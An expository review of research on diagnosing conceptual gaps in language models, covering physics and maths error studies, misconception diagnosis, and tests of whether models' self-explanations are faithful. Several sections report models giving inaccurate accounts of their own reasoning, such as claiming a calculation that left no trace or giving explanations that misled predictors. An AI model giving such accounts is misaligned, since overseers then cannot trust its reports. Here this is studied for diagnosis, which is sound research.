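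*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compares models' written reasoning about cancer cases with their final decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision didn't follow it. A mention is weak evidence of knowledge, since the model may have listed the right step among several possibilities. A small gap between reasoning and decisions isn't always a good sign either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest only because it was quicker to commit to some action, often a wrong one.

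Some apparent failures to act on knowledge have another cause. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models managed the stock of a simulated business. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 515 weeks in which supplies were under stress, but still ran out of stock in 34% of them. It ran out in only 19% of the stressed weeks it didn't diagnose, probably because the most severe problems were both easier to notice and harder to solve.

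*TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) reports more encouraging results. A model wrote a plan before running experiments in a simulated laboratory, and the researchers checked whether the plan covered each important decision. Decisions that the plan stated in full earned 87% of the available marks, compared with 62% for those it didn't mention. The plan was therefore useful for predicting what the model would do well, but less useful for finding gaps, because the model often made good decisions that it hadn't written down.

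The model still lost marks on eleven of the fully stated decisions. In nine, it followed its plan but lost the marks when it interpreted the results or wrote its report. Only the other two could be failures to follow the plan.

These studies show that newer models can still state what to do and then fail to do it, at least on tasks with many steps. How often this happens depends heavily on the task and on what counts as having stated the answer. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to show how much the gap has narrowed since 2025.

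### Three readings of a failure

A model that explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it may not have the concept at all. In that case, its definition is memorised text unconnected to how it handles examples. The name "potemkin" suggests this reading.

Alternatively, the model may have the concept but not use it on that occasion. Queloz and Beckmann point out that GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so it must have had some grasp of the idea. They argue that many mechanisms in a model contribute to each answer, and that a reliable mechanism can be inactive or be outweighed by unreliable ones. In one study they cite, models made mistakes when balancing brackets. When the researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms the models already had, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

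*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a similar example. A probe trained on the activations of a small Qwen model could separate dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's own answers caught only 45% of the dangerous cases. The activations contained the information, but the model may not have been able to use it.

The third possibility is that the model uses the right concept but applies it incorrectly. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its predictions sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when researchers forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the street map. But a later study found an accurate map in the model's activations. On unfamiliar journeys, the model tracked the taxi's position too weakly, so it sometimes confused one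 junction with another and made an illegal turn.

*From Execution to Capability* (2026) gives behavioural evidence for this reading. Researchers gave two models the same written procedures for solving scientific problems. The larger model (27 billion parameters) solved about 6 percentage points more of the problems with the procedures than without them, but the smaller one (9 billion) showed no such improvement. The procedures must have contained useful information, so the smaller model was probably unable to carry them out.

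A single failure can't show which interpretation is right, but changing the conditions can narrow the possibilities. If a model succeeds once it has a calculator or more room to reason, it probably had the concept but failed to apply it correctly. If it succeeds when the prompt repeats its own definition, it probably wasn't using the concept. If it still fails with all this help and can't recognise its mistake, it may not have the concept. Even then, Queloz and Beckmann would want to look inside the model, because a mechanism can remain inactive for reasons that no prompt reveals.

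The estimate of 13% sensitivity for definitions as a test counts every failed task as a gap in the concept. If many of the failures were mistakes in execution, the definitions didn't miss a gap in those cases, and their sensitivity to conceptual gaps could be much higher. The benchmark doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. But someone who needs the model to write a correct poem or choose the right treatment would get a wrong result in either case, and couldn't have predicted it from a correct definition.

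## Finding the fault in a written explanation

When a model defines a concept correctly but then misuses it, its written reasoning may show what went wrong, which the definition can't, because the reasoning sets out steps between the question and the answer. A reader could see whether the model misread the question, applied a wrong rule, or reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. This works only if the written steps led to the answer and the reader can recognise the faulty one.

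### A physics test that models hadn't seen

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues tried this kind of reading on 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The physics is standard textbook material, but the questions were new and had not appeared online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The researchers also had results from 267 first-year physics students.

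They gave each question to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash 30 times, as a screenshot that often included a hand-drawn picture. The prompt told the model to describe the picture, then work through the physics, then choose an option. The researchers read all 1,890 responses, including the ones with right answers, and judged three things separately:

- whether the description matched the picture
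- whether the physics was right, even if the description was wrong
- whether the chosen option followed from the reasoning

Gemini 3 Flash answered 97% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning, the working a model can do before it replies, while the Gemini models had theirs on.

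In question 4, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. A drone flies at constant speed from one bank to the other. The task is to compare the drone's speed as Alice measures it with its speed as Roberto measures it. One option is that nobody can tell without knowing the speeds of the boat and the drone.

In the picture, the drone flies across the river at right angles to the boat's path. Relative to Alice, it moves across and falls behind, so she measures a higher speed than Roberto does. If the drone flies at 5 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, Alice measures √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8. Her measurement is higher than his whatever the two speeds are, and 84% of the students chose that answer.

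GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" all 30 times. It described the drone as flying partly downstream, in the boat's direction, and its answer would have been right if the drone had flown that way. Suppose the drone's 5 metres per second were made up of 4 across the river and 3 downstream. If the boat moved downstream at 3, Alice would see only the movement across and measure 4, which is less than Roberto's 5. If the boat moved at 8, she would measure √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4, which is more. The researchers therefore classed all 30 responses as correct physics applied to a misread picture.

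GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests that it can combine velocities and that practice on relative velocity would do little to help it answer this question. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that it can't combine them.

### Testing the diagnosis

Tufino and colleagues later reran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning set to medium and to high. More reasoning should help if the model had got the physics wrong, but should help less if it had misread the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the six questions where GPT-5.2 had done worst.

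| Question | Main fault in the text | No extended reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 (orbital motion) | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| 4 (drone) | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 16 (liquid on a slope with friction) | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | Picture | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 15 (liquid on a frictionless slope) | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |

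The results for questions 17, 21, 4 and 16 fit the diagnosis, but those for questions 15 and 20 don't, because reasoning alone should not have corrected so many misread pictures. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning has mixed effects on questions with complex pictures, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

The extra reasoning may have led the model to interpret the picture again. The original fault in question 15 may also have been partly in the model's physics. A model with a wrong idea of how liquid settles on a slope might describe the picture to match that idea, and a reader would see only a bad description. Tufino and colleagues caution that they classified the text, not the process that produced it.

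A better test changes only the suspected cause. The researchers did this with question 1, where the English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in Einstein's relativity. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97% of runs, but when the researchers replaced the word with "attached", it answered correctly in 80%. An equivalent test for question 4 would add a sentence saying that the drone flies at right angles to the boat. If GPT-5.2 then answered correctly, the diagnosis would be much more secure, but the study doesn't include this test.

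Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, also classified errors by hand and then tried to act on what they found. They read 583 wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Llama-3.3-70B. Only 32 contained what they called an error in knowledge of concepts, such as a misremembered formula. Errors in logic were far more common (230), followed by misunderstandings of the problem (185) and mistakes in calculation or algebra (135). In 37 cases, the model reached the right conclusion and then gave a different final answer.

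The number of conceptual errors depends on which errors count as conceptual. The largest class of logical errors, with 77 cases, was misapplying a theorem, often where its conditions didn't hold. A teacher might well call that a failure to understand the theorem.

The researchers then wrote a prompt that warned against the common errors, for example by asking whether the solution had used every condition in the problem. One problem asked for the smallest possible number of eggs in a collection of at least 200. Llama had answered 157, but with the new prompt it gave the correct answer, 313. Over 4,300 problems, the prompt reduced Llama's wrong answers only from about 1,111 to 1,079. For another model, Qwen3-32B, wrong answers fell from about 692 to 443, but a vaguer warning about logic and careful reading also reduced them to 474. Yoshida and colleagues didn't check whether the errors that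 disappeared were the ones they had warned about, so these results are weak support for the detailed diagnosis.

### How stable the faults were

Question 17 is about how a pendulum with a rigid rod moves in free fall. The rod keeps the weight moving in a circle at constant speed, and GPT-5.2 explained this correctly in 18 of 30 runs. In the other 12, it wrote that the circular motion couldn't continue and the weight would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. A reader who saw only one response would have concluded that the model either understood the pendulum or didn't, and missed that its understanding was unstable.

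On other questions, the error hardly varied. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in every run of question 4 and in 93% of runs of question 15, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 87% of runs of question 20. The students' wrong answers were more spread out. Tufino and colleagues take this as a sign that models' errors and students' misconceptions arise in different ways.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion well. Thirty runs of one model are more like one student answering 30 times than like 30 students, and one student with a firm misconception would also keep choosing the same option. The statistical test covered right answers as well as wrong ones, so the models' higher accuracy alone would make their answers look more concentrated.

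The wrong options the models chose are better evidence. On six questions, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in at least 40% of runs, and that option was never the students' most common wrong choice. In the multiple-choice study by Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, about half of the models' errors matched the students' most common wrong choice. The pictures may account for much of the difference, since few students would misread the drone's path.

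### Right answers with faulty steps

Because the researchers also read the responses with right answers, they found faults that they would have missed by looking only at the score. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 responses to question 15 but still answered correctly every time, because the mistake concerned one of the wrong options. It gave only 19 wrong answers on the whole test. In one response to question 16, GPT-5.2 concluded that the surface of the water in a sliding container would be steeper than the slope itself, which is physically impossible, but then misread the options and picked the right one.

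These faults matter to a reader looking for gaps, since the same misreading could lead to a wrong answer on another question. But the answer may not have depended on the faulty text. The Gemini models did their extended reasoning before they wrote the description, so they may already have reached an answer.

Checking every step by hand is slow and involves judgement, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses problems whose solutions a program can check. Each problem states how several quantities depend on each other, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for one of them. The program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

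Only 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid solution at 15 operations, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid solutions were well formed and had no arithmetic errors, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the solution with the problem. For example, a step might use the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in each manatee. If both happen to be 21, the answer is still right. Some of the right answers were probably also lucky, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

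The researchers then trained models on solutions whose opening steps they had scrambled into a random string of words and symbols. With the first 30% of the steps scrambled, the model wrote nothing that passed the checker, but it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any steps. The scrambled text evidently helped the model in a way a reader couldn't follow, so a reader can't conclude from nonsense in a model's working that the model has no method.

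Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying these figures to the most advanced models, which are thousands of times larger and learn from ordinary text. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found a similar separation in commercial models, though on an unusual task. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count the identical items in a list. Each model counted reliably up to a certain length, typically about 50 items, and failed abruptly on longer lists.

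Dai and Fan classified the visible reasoning behind 697 wrong responses. In 434 of them, a reader could not have derived the answer from the reasoning. Some of these models described careful counting without doing any, some ran out of space, and some gave a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Of 80 correct answers for lists longer than the model could usually count, 30 also came without a completed count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct.

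The fault was easy to find in other responses. In 95 of them, the model counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong. Counting identical items is a hard case for written reasoning, because a note such as "50 so far" can't be matched to a place in the list. When the same researchers asked models to keep track of objects that changed places, extended reasoning helped 12 of 13 models. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so steps that seem to be missing may have been in the full version.

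Neither study measured how faithfully the written steps reflect what the model computed, and measuring that requires other methods. Frontier models are also solving more hard problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves no steps to read.

### Language models as readers

People can't read thousands of explanations for every model, so another language model will often read them instead. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from students' explanations.

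Deciding whether an explanation is right seems to be the easiest part. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o grade more than 1,100 students' written answers to three questions about energy and momentum. For each question, the share it marked fully correct was within 3 percentage points of a human grader's. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.65 and 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

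GPT-4o also flagged some correct answers that had incorrect explanations. One student correctly said that a bullet would make a steel block move faster than a wooden one, but believed that the collision with the wood didn't conserve momentum. The model sorted such errors into categories that the original multiple-choice options didn't cover. However, the human grader checked only whether the answers and explanations were correct, and didn't check the categories. A category such as "misapplying momentum principle" is too broad to predict what the student will get wrong next.

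Right answers with wrong reasons are harder to find when they are rare. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, each with a multiple-choice answer and a short explanation. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

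Only 1.6% of the responses combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, and two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these. In both questions, a common wrong method happened to give the right answer for the numbers used. A small model trained on the Eedi data found only 57% of the cases in the test set, apparently because it had learned to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash found 84%, but raised about four false alarms for every real case.

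A follow-up, Imran and Bulathwela's *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), tested a smaller model, Gemma 4, which could also mark an explanation as too brief to judge. It found 84% of the flawed explanations but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. Because sound explanations were far more common, only about one in nine flagged explanations was actually flawed. Giving the model a description of the expected method reduced the false alarm rate from 25% to 18% without changing how many flawed explanations it found.

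The explanations averaged only 16 words, and many didn't contain enough evidence for anyone to judge. For most of the flawed cases that Gemma 4 marked as unclear, the human experts couldn't name a misconception either. Language models usually write much longer explanations, so this should be less of a problem for them.

Imran and Bulathwela did run one test on text written by language models. They had Gemini 3 Flash check flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. It detected an error in 93.5% of the solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of those with right answers. Even a good reader is therefore more likely to miss a fault when there is no wrong answer to signal it.

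### Finding the first wrong step

To diagnose a gap, a reader needs to know that the reasoning went wrong and where. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions and asked them to find the first incorrect step. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o had | School problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and wrong solution | 54% | 39% |
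| The same, plus a correct solution | 64% | 44% |
| The same, plus a corrected version of the wrong solution | 65% | 49% |
| Random guessing | 18% | 10% |

A correct solution may use a different method and number of steps from the wrong one, which makes the two hard to compare. A corrected version of the wrong solution keeps its method and changes only what is necessary. This helped most of the models, but the comparison can fail if the model corrects the solution badly. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, often left the first error in place and added further false steps to reach the known answer. Its accuracy on the school problems fell from 45% to 19%.

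A model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted its ability to find the error in someone else's solution. When the error was a misunderstanding of the question, the models also tended to locate it much later than it occurred. A reader who does the same might blame the physics in GPT-5.2's answer about the drone, when the fault was in the description of the picture.

These models date from 2024. Gemini 3 Flash's later results suggest that newer models are better at noticing that a solution contains an error, but this is easier than locating the error.

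### Naming the misconception

Two competitions run by Eedi tested the last step in the diagnosis. In the first, held in 2024, entrants received a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and ranked the misconceptions that might explain it. The data contained 1,857 questions and 2,587 misconceptions. An entry scored 1 if the right misconception came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with zero if it was not in the top 25.

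*Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used the same data and scoring for language models. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the questions but averaged only 0.27 at naming the misconceptions. Part of the difficulty was in the scoring. The model described each misconception in its own words, and the researchers matched the description to the official list by text similarity, so a good description with unusual wording could score badly.

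The later competition included students' explanations. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) describes its data as 36,695 examples, each labelled as correct, as showing a particular misconception, or as neither because the explanation was vague or irrelevant.

*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) criticises the Eedi labels for being very general and for appearing in both the training and test data. A system can do well on the test by recognising misconceptions it saw in training. That skill would be of limited use for diagnosing a language model, which may have misconceptions that no teacher has catalogued.

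Ross and Andreas's method, MISTAKE, includes a check for diagnoses that are too general. One model proposes a misconception to explain a wrong answer, and another answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If the second model gives the same wrong answer, the diagnosis gets more weight in training. For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. If a student answers 17, the diagnosis "believes the range is the largest number" leads to the same answer. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is also true of the student, but it fits almost any wrong answer, so it doesn't predict 17 in particular. Training with this check raised a small Llama model's score from 0.18 to 0.20.

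A diagnosis can pass the check and still be wrong if another misconception leads to the same answer, as with the two mal-rules that both give x = 6 for 3(x + 4) = 18. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give the example of a student who writes (−2)² = −4. The student may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Suppose that, given this answer, each rule is 40% likely and a slip is 20% likely. A reader who sees only the question and the answer can then be right at most 40% of the time.

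Xu and Yu prove that a language model can't overcome this limit by reasoning about the answer longer, because its reasoning adds no new information about the student. The reader needs the student's working or their answer to another question, such as (−3)². A student who keeps the minus sign would get −9, one who multiplies by 2 would get −6, and one who uses the correct rule would get 9.

If a language model made the same error, its working might already show whether it had calculated −(2 × 2) or (−2) × 2. It would still be worth asking for (−3)² in a new conversation, because the model may not have used that working to reach its first answer.

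## Whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

Suppose a model writes (−2)² = −4 and says that it squared the 2 and put the minus sign back. If it really multiplied −2 by 2, it would answer 8 for 4², but anyone who relied on its explanation would expect 16. The explanation would be plausible but not *faithful*, because it wouldn't match what determined the answer.

An explanation can be faithful, meaning it describes how the model got its answer, and still be wrong about the subject. Suppose a model says that (−2)² is −4 and explains, "I squared the 2 and kept the minus sign." This mistaken explanation is useful for diagnosis because it shows which rule needs correcting. If the model instead explains that a negative times a negative is positive, it has stated a correct rule, but that rule gives 4, so it can't be how the model got −4.

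*Mind the Gap* compared how plausible and how faithful models' own explanations were, in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but the reasoning they suggested differed from the models' actual reasoning.

### A correct account of a sum done another way

Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

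The model's explanation correctly describes schoolbook addition, but it doesn't match the method the researchers found the model using. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them.

The difference would matter if the model made a mistake. If its rough estimate were ten too low, it would answer 85, the same answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. A teacher who believed the model's explanation would work on carrying. But forgetting to carry causes errors only when the last digits add up to ten or more, while a bad estimate could also cause a wrong answer to 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry.

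One addition problem doesn't show that models' explanations are generally unfaithful, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. In the same work, when Claude needed the square root of 0.64 in its written reasoning, the researchers found the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64, in the model's computation. But when Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation and the researchers could find no trace of it.

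### Whether a later account is only more text

Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's account of an answer is just more predicted text. A real explanation would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the answer, and Sarkar argues that a model that can't access these can't reflect them in its account. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't make the explanation any better grounded.

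Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and the answer was yes. That answer came from the same source as the cases, so it was not independent evidence that they were real.

The argument shows that a model's explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but the explanation could still be accurate even if the model doesn't inspect its own reasoning. For example, a model that learned a wrong rule for brackets from worked examples might both apply and state the rule, because it learned to do both from the same text. Researchers need an indirect test of how often this happens, because nobody has a complete record of a model's reasoning to compare with its explanation.

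For some years the usual test was to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If the hint changed the model's answer but the explanation didn't mention it, the explanation was unfaithful. Newer models mostly ignore such hints, so the test now finds little even if their explanations are unfaithful in other ways. Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

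### Measuring the gain in prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Their test has four steps:

1. The *reference model*, whose explanations are under test, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a *counterfactual question*, which differs from the original in one or two details.
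3. A *predictor*, another language model, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual question. It predicts the reference model's answer to the counterfactual question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model answers the counterfactual question, and the researchers score both predictions.

For example, the reference model might judge that an elderly patient has heart disease and give age as the reason. The counterfactual patient is younger but otherwise the same. A predictor who trusts the explanation will expect the judgement to change.

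The improvement in the predictor's accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalized gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The normalized gain is therefore 0.0955/0.2750, so the explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 34.7%. This is a net figure, since an explanation can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

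The study covered 18 reference models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. The questions came from seven public datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. Every model's explanations helped on average, with a normalized gain ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no such trend. Using the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations they give to users led to the same conclusions.

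A perfect gain was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that even removing a comma can change a model's output, which an observer could mistake for a sign of an unfaithful explanation. To measure the effect of this inconsistency, Mayne and colleagues repeatedly questioned two of the models and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. This highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

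### Explanations by other models

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the reference model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
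| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers. They also mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

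Explanations from a model that hadn't produced the answer gave 88% to 95% of each gain, so most of what the explanations conveyed was why a competent model might give such an answer, such as that chest pain suggests heart disease. A gap peculiar to one model would have to show up in the remaining 5% to 12%, which only the model's own explanations provided. That share could be larger on questions where the model has an unusual idea, but these averages can't show that.

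Some of the gain may come from the explanation making the first answer sound firm, regardless of the reasons it gives. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%.

### When every predictor is misled

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the reference model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for the smallest models, but it was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

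In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, although its explanation would have led a reader to expect it to go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

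Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. In the income questions, predictors were more likely to be misled when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age changed. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task. The income results don't fit the suspicion that models hide their use of sensitive features such as sex, although the dilemma above does.

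The study used yes-or-no questions about cases with a short list of named features. Decisions like these are easy to explain, because "mainly the patient's age" can describe one almost fully. A wrong idea about free fall or borrowing isn't a weight on one feature, and it may be harder to put into words. The gain is also an average, as the researchers stress, so a good score for a model doesn't make any one of its explanations safe to rely on.

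A low score is ambiguous too. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a Llama model to behave according to its own stated rules. The accuracy of predictors who hadn't seen the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, partly because vague rules had pushed the model toward generic good behaviour. The rules then had less to add, so the normalized gain fell even though the training was meant to bring behaviour and explanation closer together.

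### People as predictors

The predictors in these studies are language models, and a person who reads the same explanation may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models on general-knowledge questions that need some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The follow-up questions either changed a word, a quantity or an assumption, or were written by language models.

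Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of this improvement may have come from the judges answering more often, since they were allowed to decline to guess. Before it saw explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often declined.

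The 28 participants' prediction accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. For a teacher or an engineer, this is worse than learning nothing, because they would be more confident in a diagnosis that was hardly any better.

Participants' comments help explain the result. Participants did well when the follow-up question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation, but got stuck when it changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. In some cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

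The result also depends on how researchers write the follow-up questions. People gained 6 points on questions that added background facts and lost 2 on those written by GPT-3.5. The language-model judges agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers.

### Whether the stated reasons are enough

An explanation can improve predictions while leaving out much of what determined the answer. Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraud and gives as its reasons the high amount and the distance from the cardholder's home. If these reasons are sufficient, the model should also flag other large, distant payments. If it flags only half of them, other factors also affected its decision.

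Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, turn this idea into a test for explanations in ordinary prose. The model first answers an input and explains its answer. Then, given only the explanation, it writes other inputs that would fit the explanation and answers those too. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. They found that the models' explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency had little to do with a model's size or accuracy.

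The test is lenient because each model writes the inputs that the researchers use to judge it. But any test requires a choice of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's answers vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, the bank's model might flag every large, distant payment made at night but few made by day. Its explanation would then pass a test that used only night-time payments.

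This result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' gains, because an explanation that accounts for a third of a predictor's errors is useful but still far from complete.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) examined each stated reason separately. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched invented clients with financial advisers, or rated how risky a prompt was, and named the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers then changed each factor alone to see if the output changed, and kept each factor while removing the others to see if the output stayed the same.

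The models' rankings of their three factors agreed only partly with the measured effects, with average correlations of about 0.35 on the adviser task and between 0.43 and 0.58 on the risk task. In about 58% of adviser recommendations, at least one factor the model hadn't named had a stronger effect than one it had named. On the risk task, this happened in 26% of cases when the researchers changed factors and 9% when they kept them.

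The 58% probably overstates how badly the models chose. Each client had 18 features, so the researchers compared the strongest of the 15 features a model didn't name with the weakest of the three it did. They estimated each effect from only three trials, and the highest of 15 rough estimates will often be high by luck. Each risky prompt contained only three or four risks, so a model that correctly named three could have missed at most one.

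Across the risky prompts, the models named attempts to bypass safety rules more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected their ratings more. This result is harder to attribute to luck than the previous one. The models may have named the risk that sounded most serious. Someone who used these reasons to correct the ratings would start with bypass attempts instead of the risks that had more effect.

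### Naming a bias after seeing the answers

A model can also give an expert-sounding diagnosis of its own error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked who had written which. The 17-year-old had written formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was unsure if he was happy, while the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets.

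Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, below the 33% expected from guessing, though its stated confidence averaged 88%. In 38 of 42 sessions, DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults. Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, usually about its own reasoning. No other model used these words nearly as often.

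Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible writing than as a readout of what produced the judgement. The figures support some caution, but they don't show that DeepSeek V4's diagnosis was false. Its mistakes did follow the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people, and a model that makes more stereotyped mistakes has more to admit. The model also can't be said to have failed to learn from its diagnosis, because each session was separate and it had no chance to try again.

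GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 each gave the teenager's answer to an adult in 34 of 42 sessions, almost as often as DeepSeek V4. Yet GPT-4o mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations, and Grok 4.5 in 5 of 113. Only DeepSeek V4 mentioned them regularly, so a reader who relied on such mentions to find the error would have missed it in the other two models. DeepSeek V4 also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which suggests that its self-criticism may partly reflect a polite style.

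The timing also weakens the evidence. Once a model knows that a teenager wrote the formal answer, it can work out that it had associated formality with age without any knowledge of itself. The reasons the models gave before Lee revealed the ages are more useful. Some mentioned the emotional maturity of the teenager's answer. That is poor evidence of his age, but it would let a reader predict that the model will mistake other formal writing by teenagers for the work of adults. The study used only three texts, so it couldn't test that prediction.

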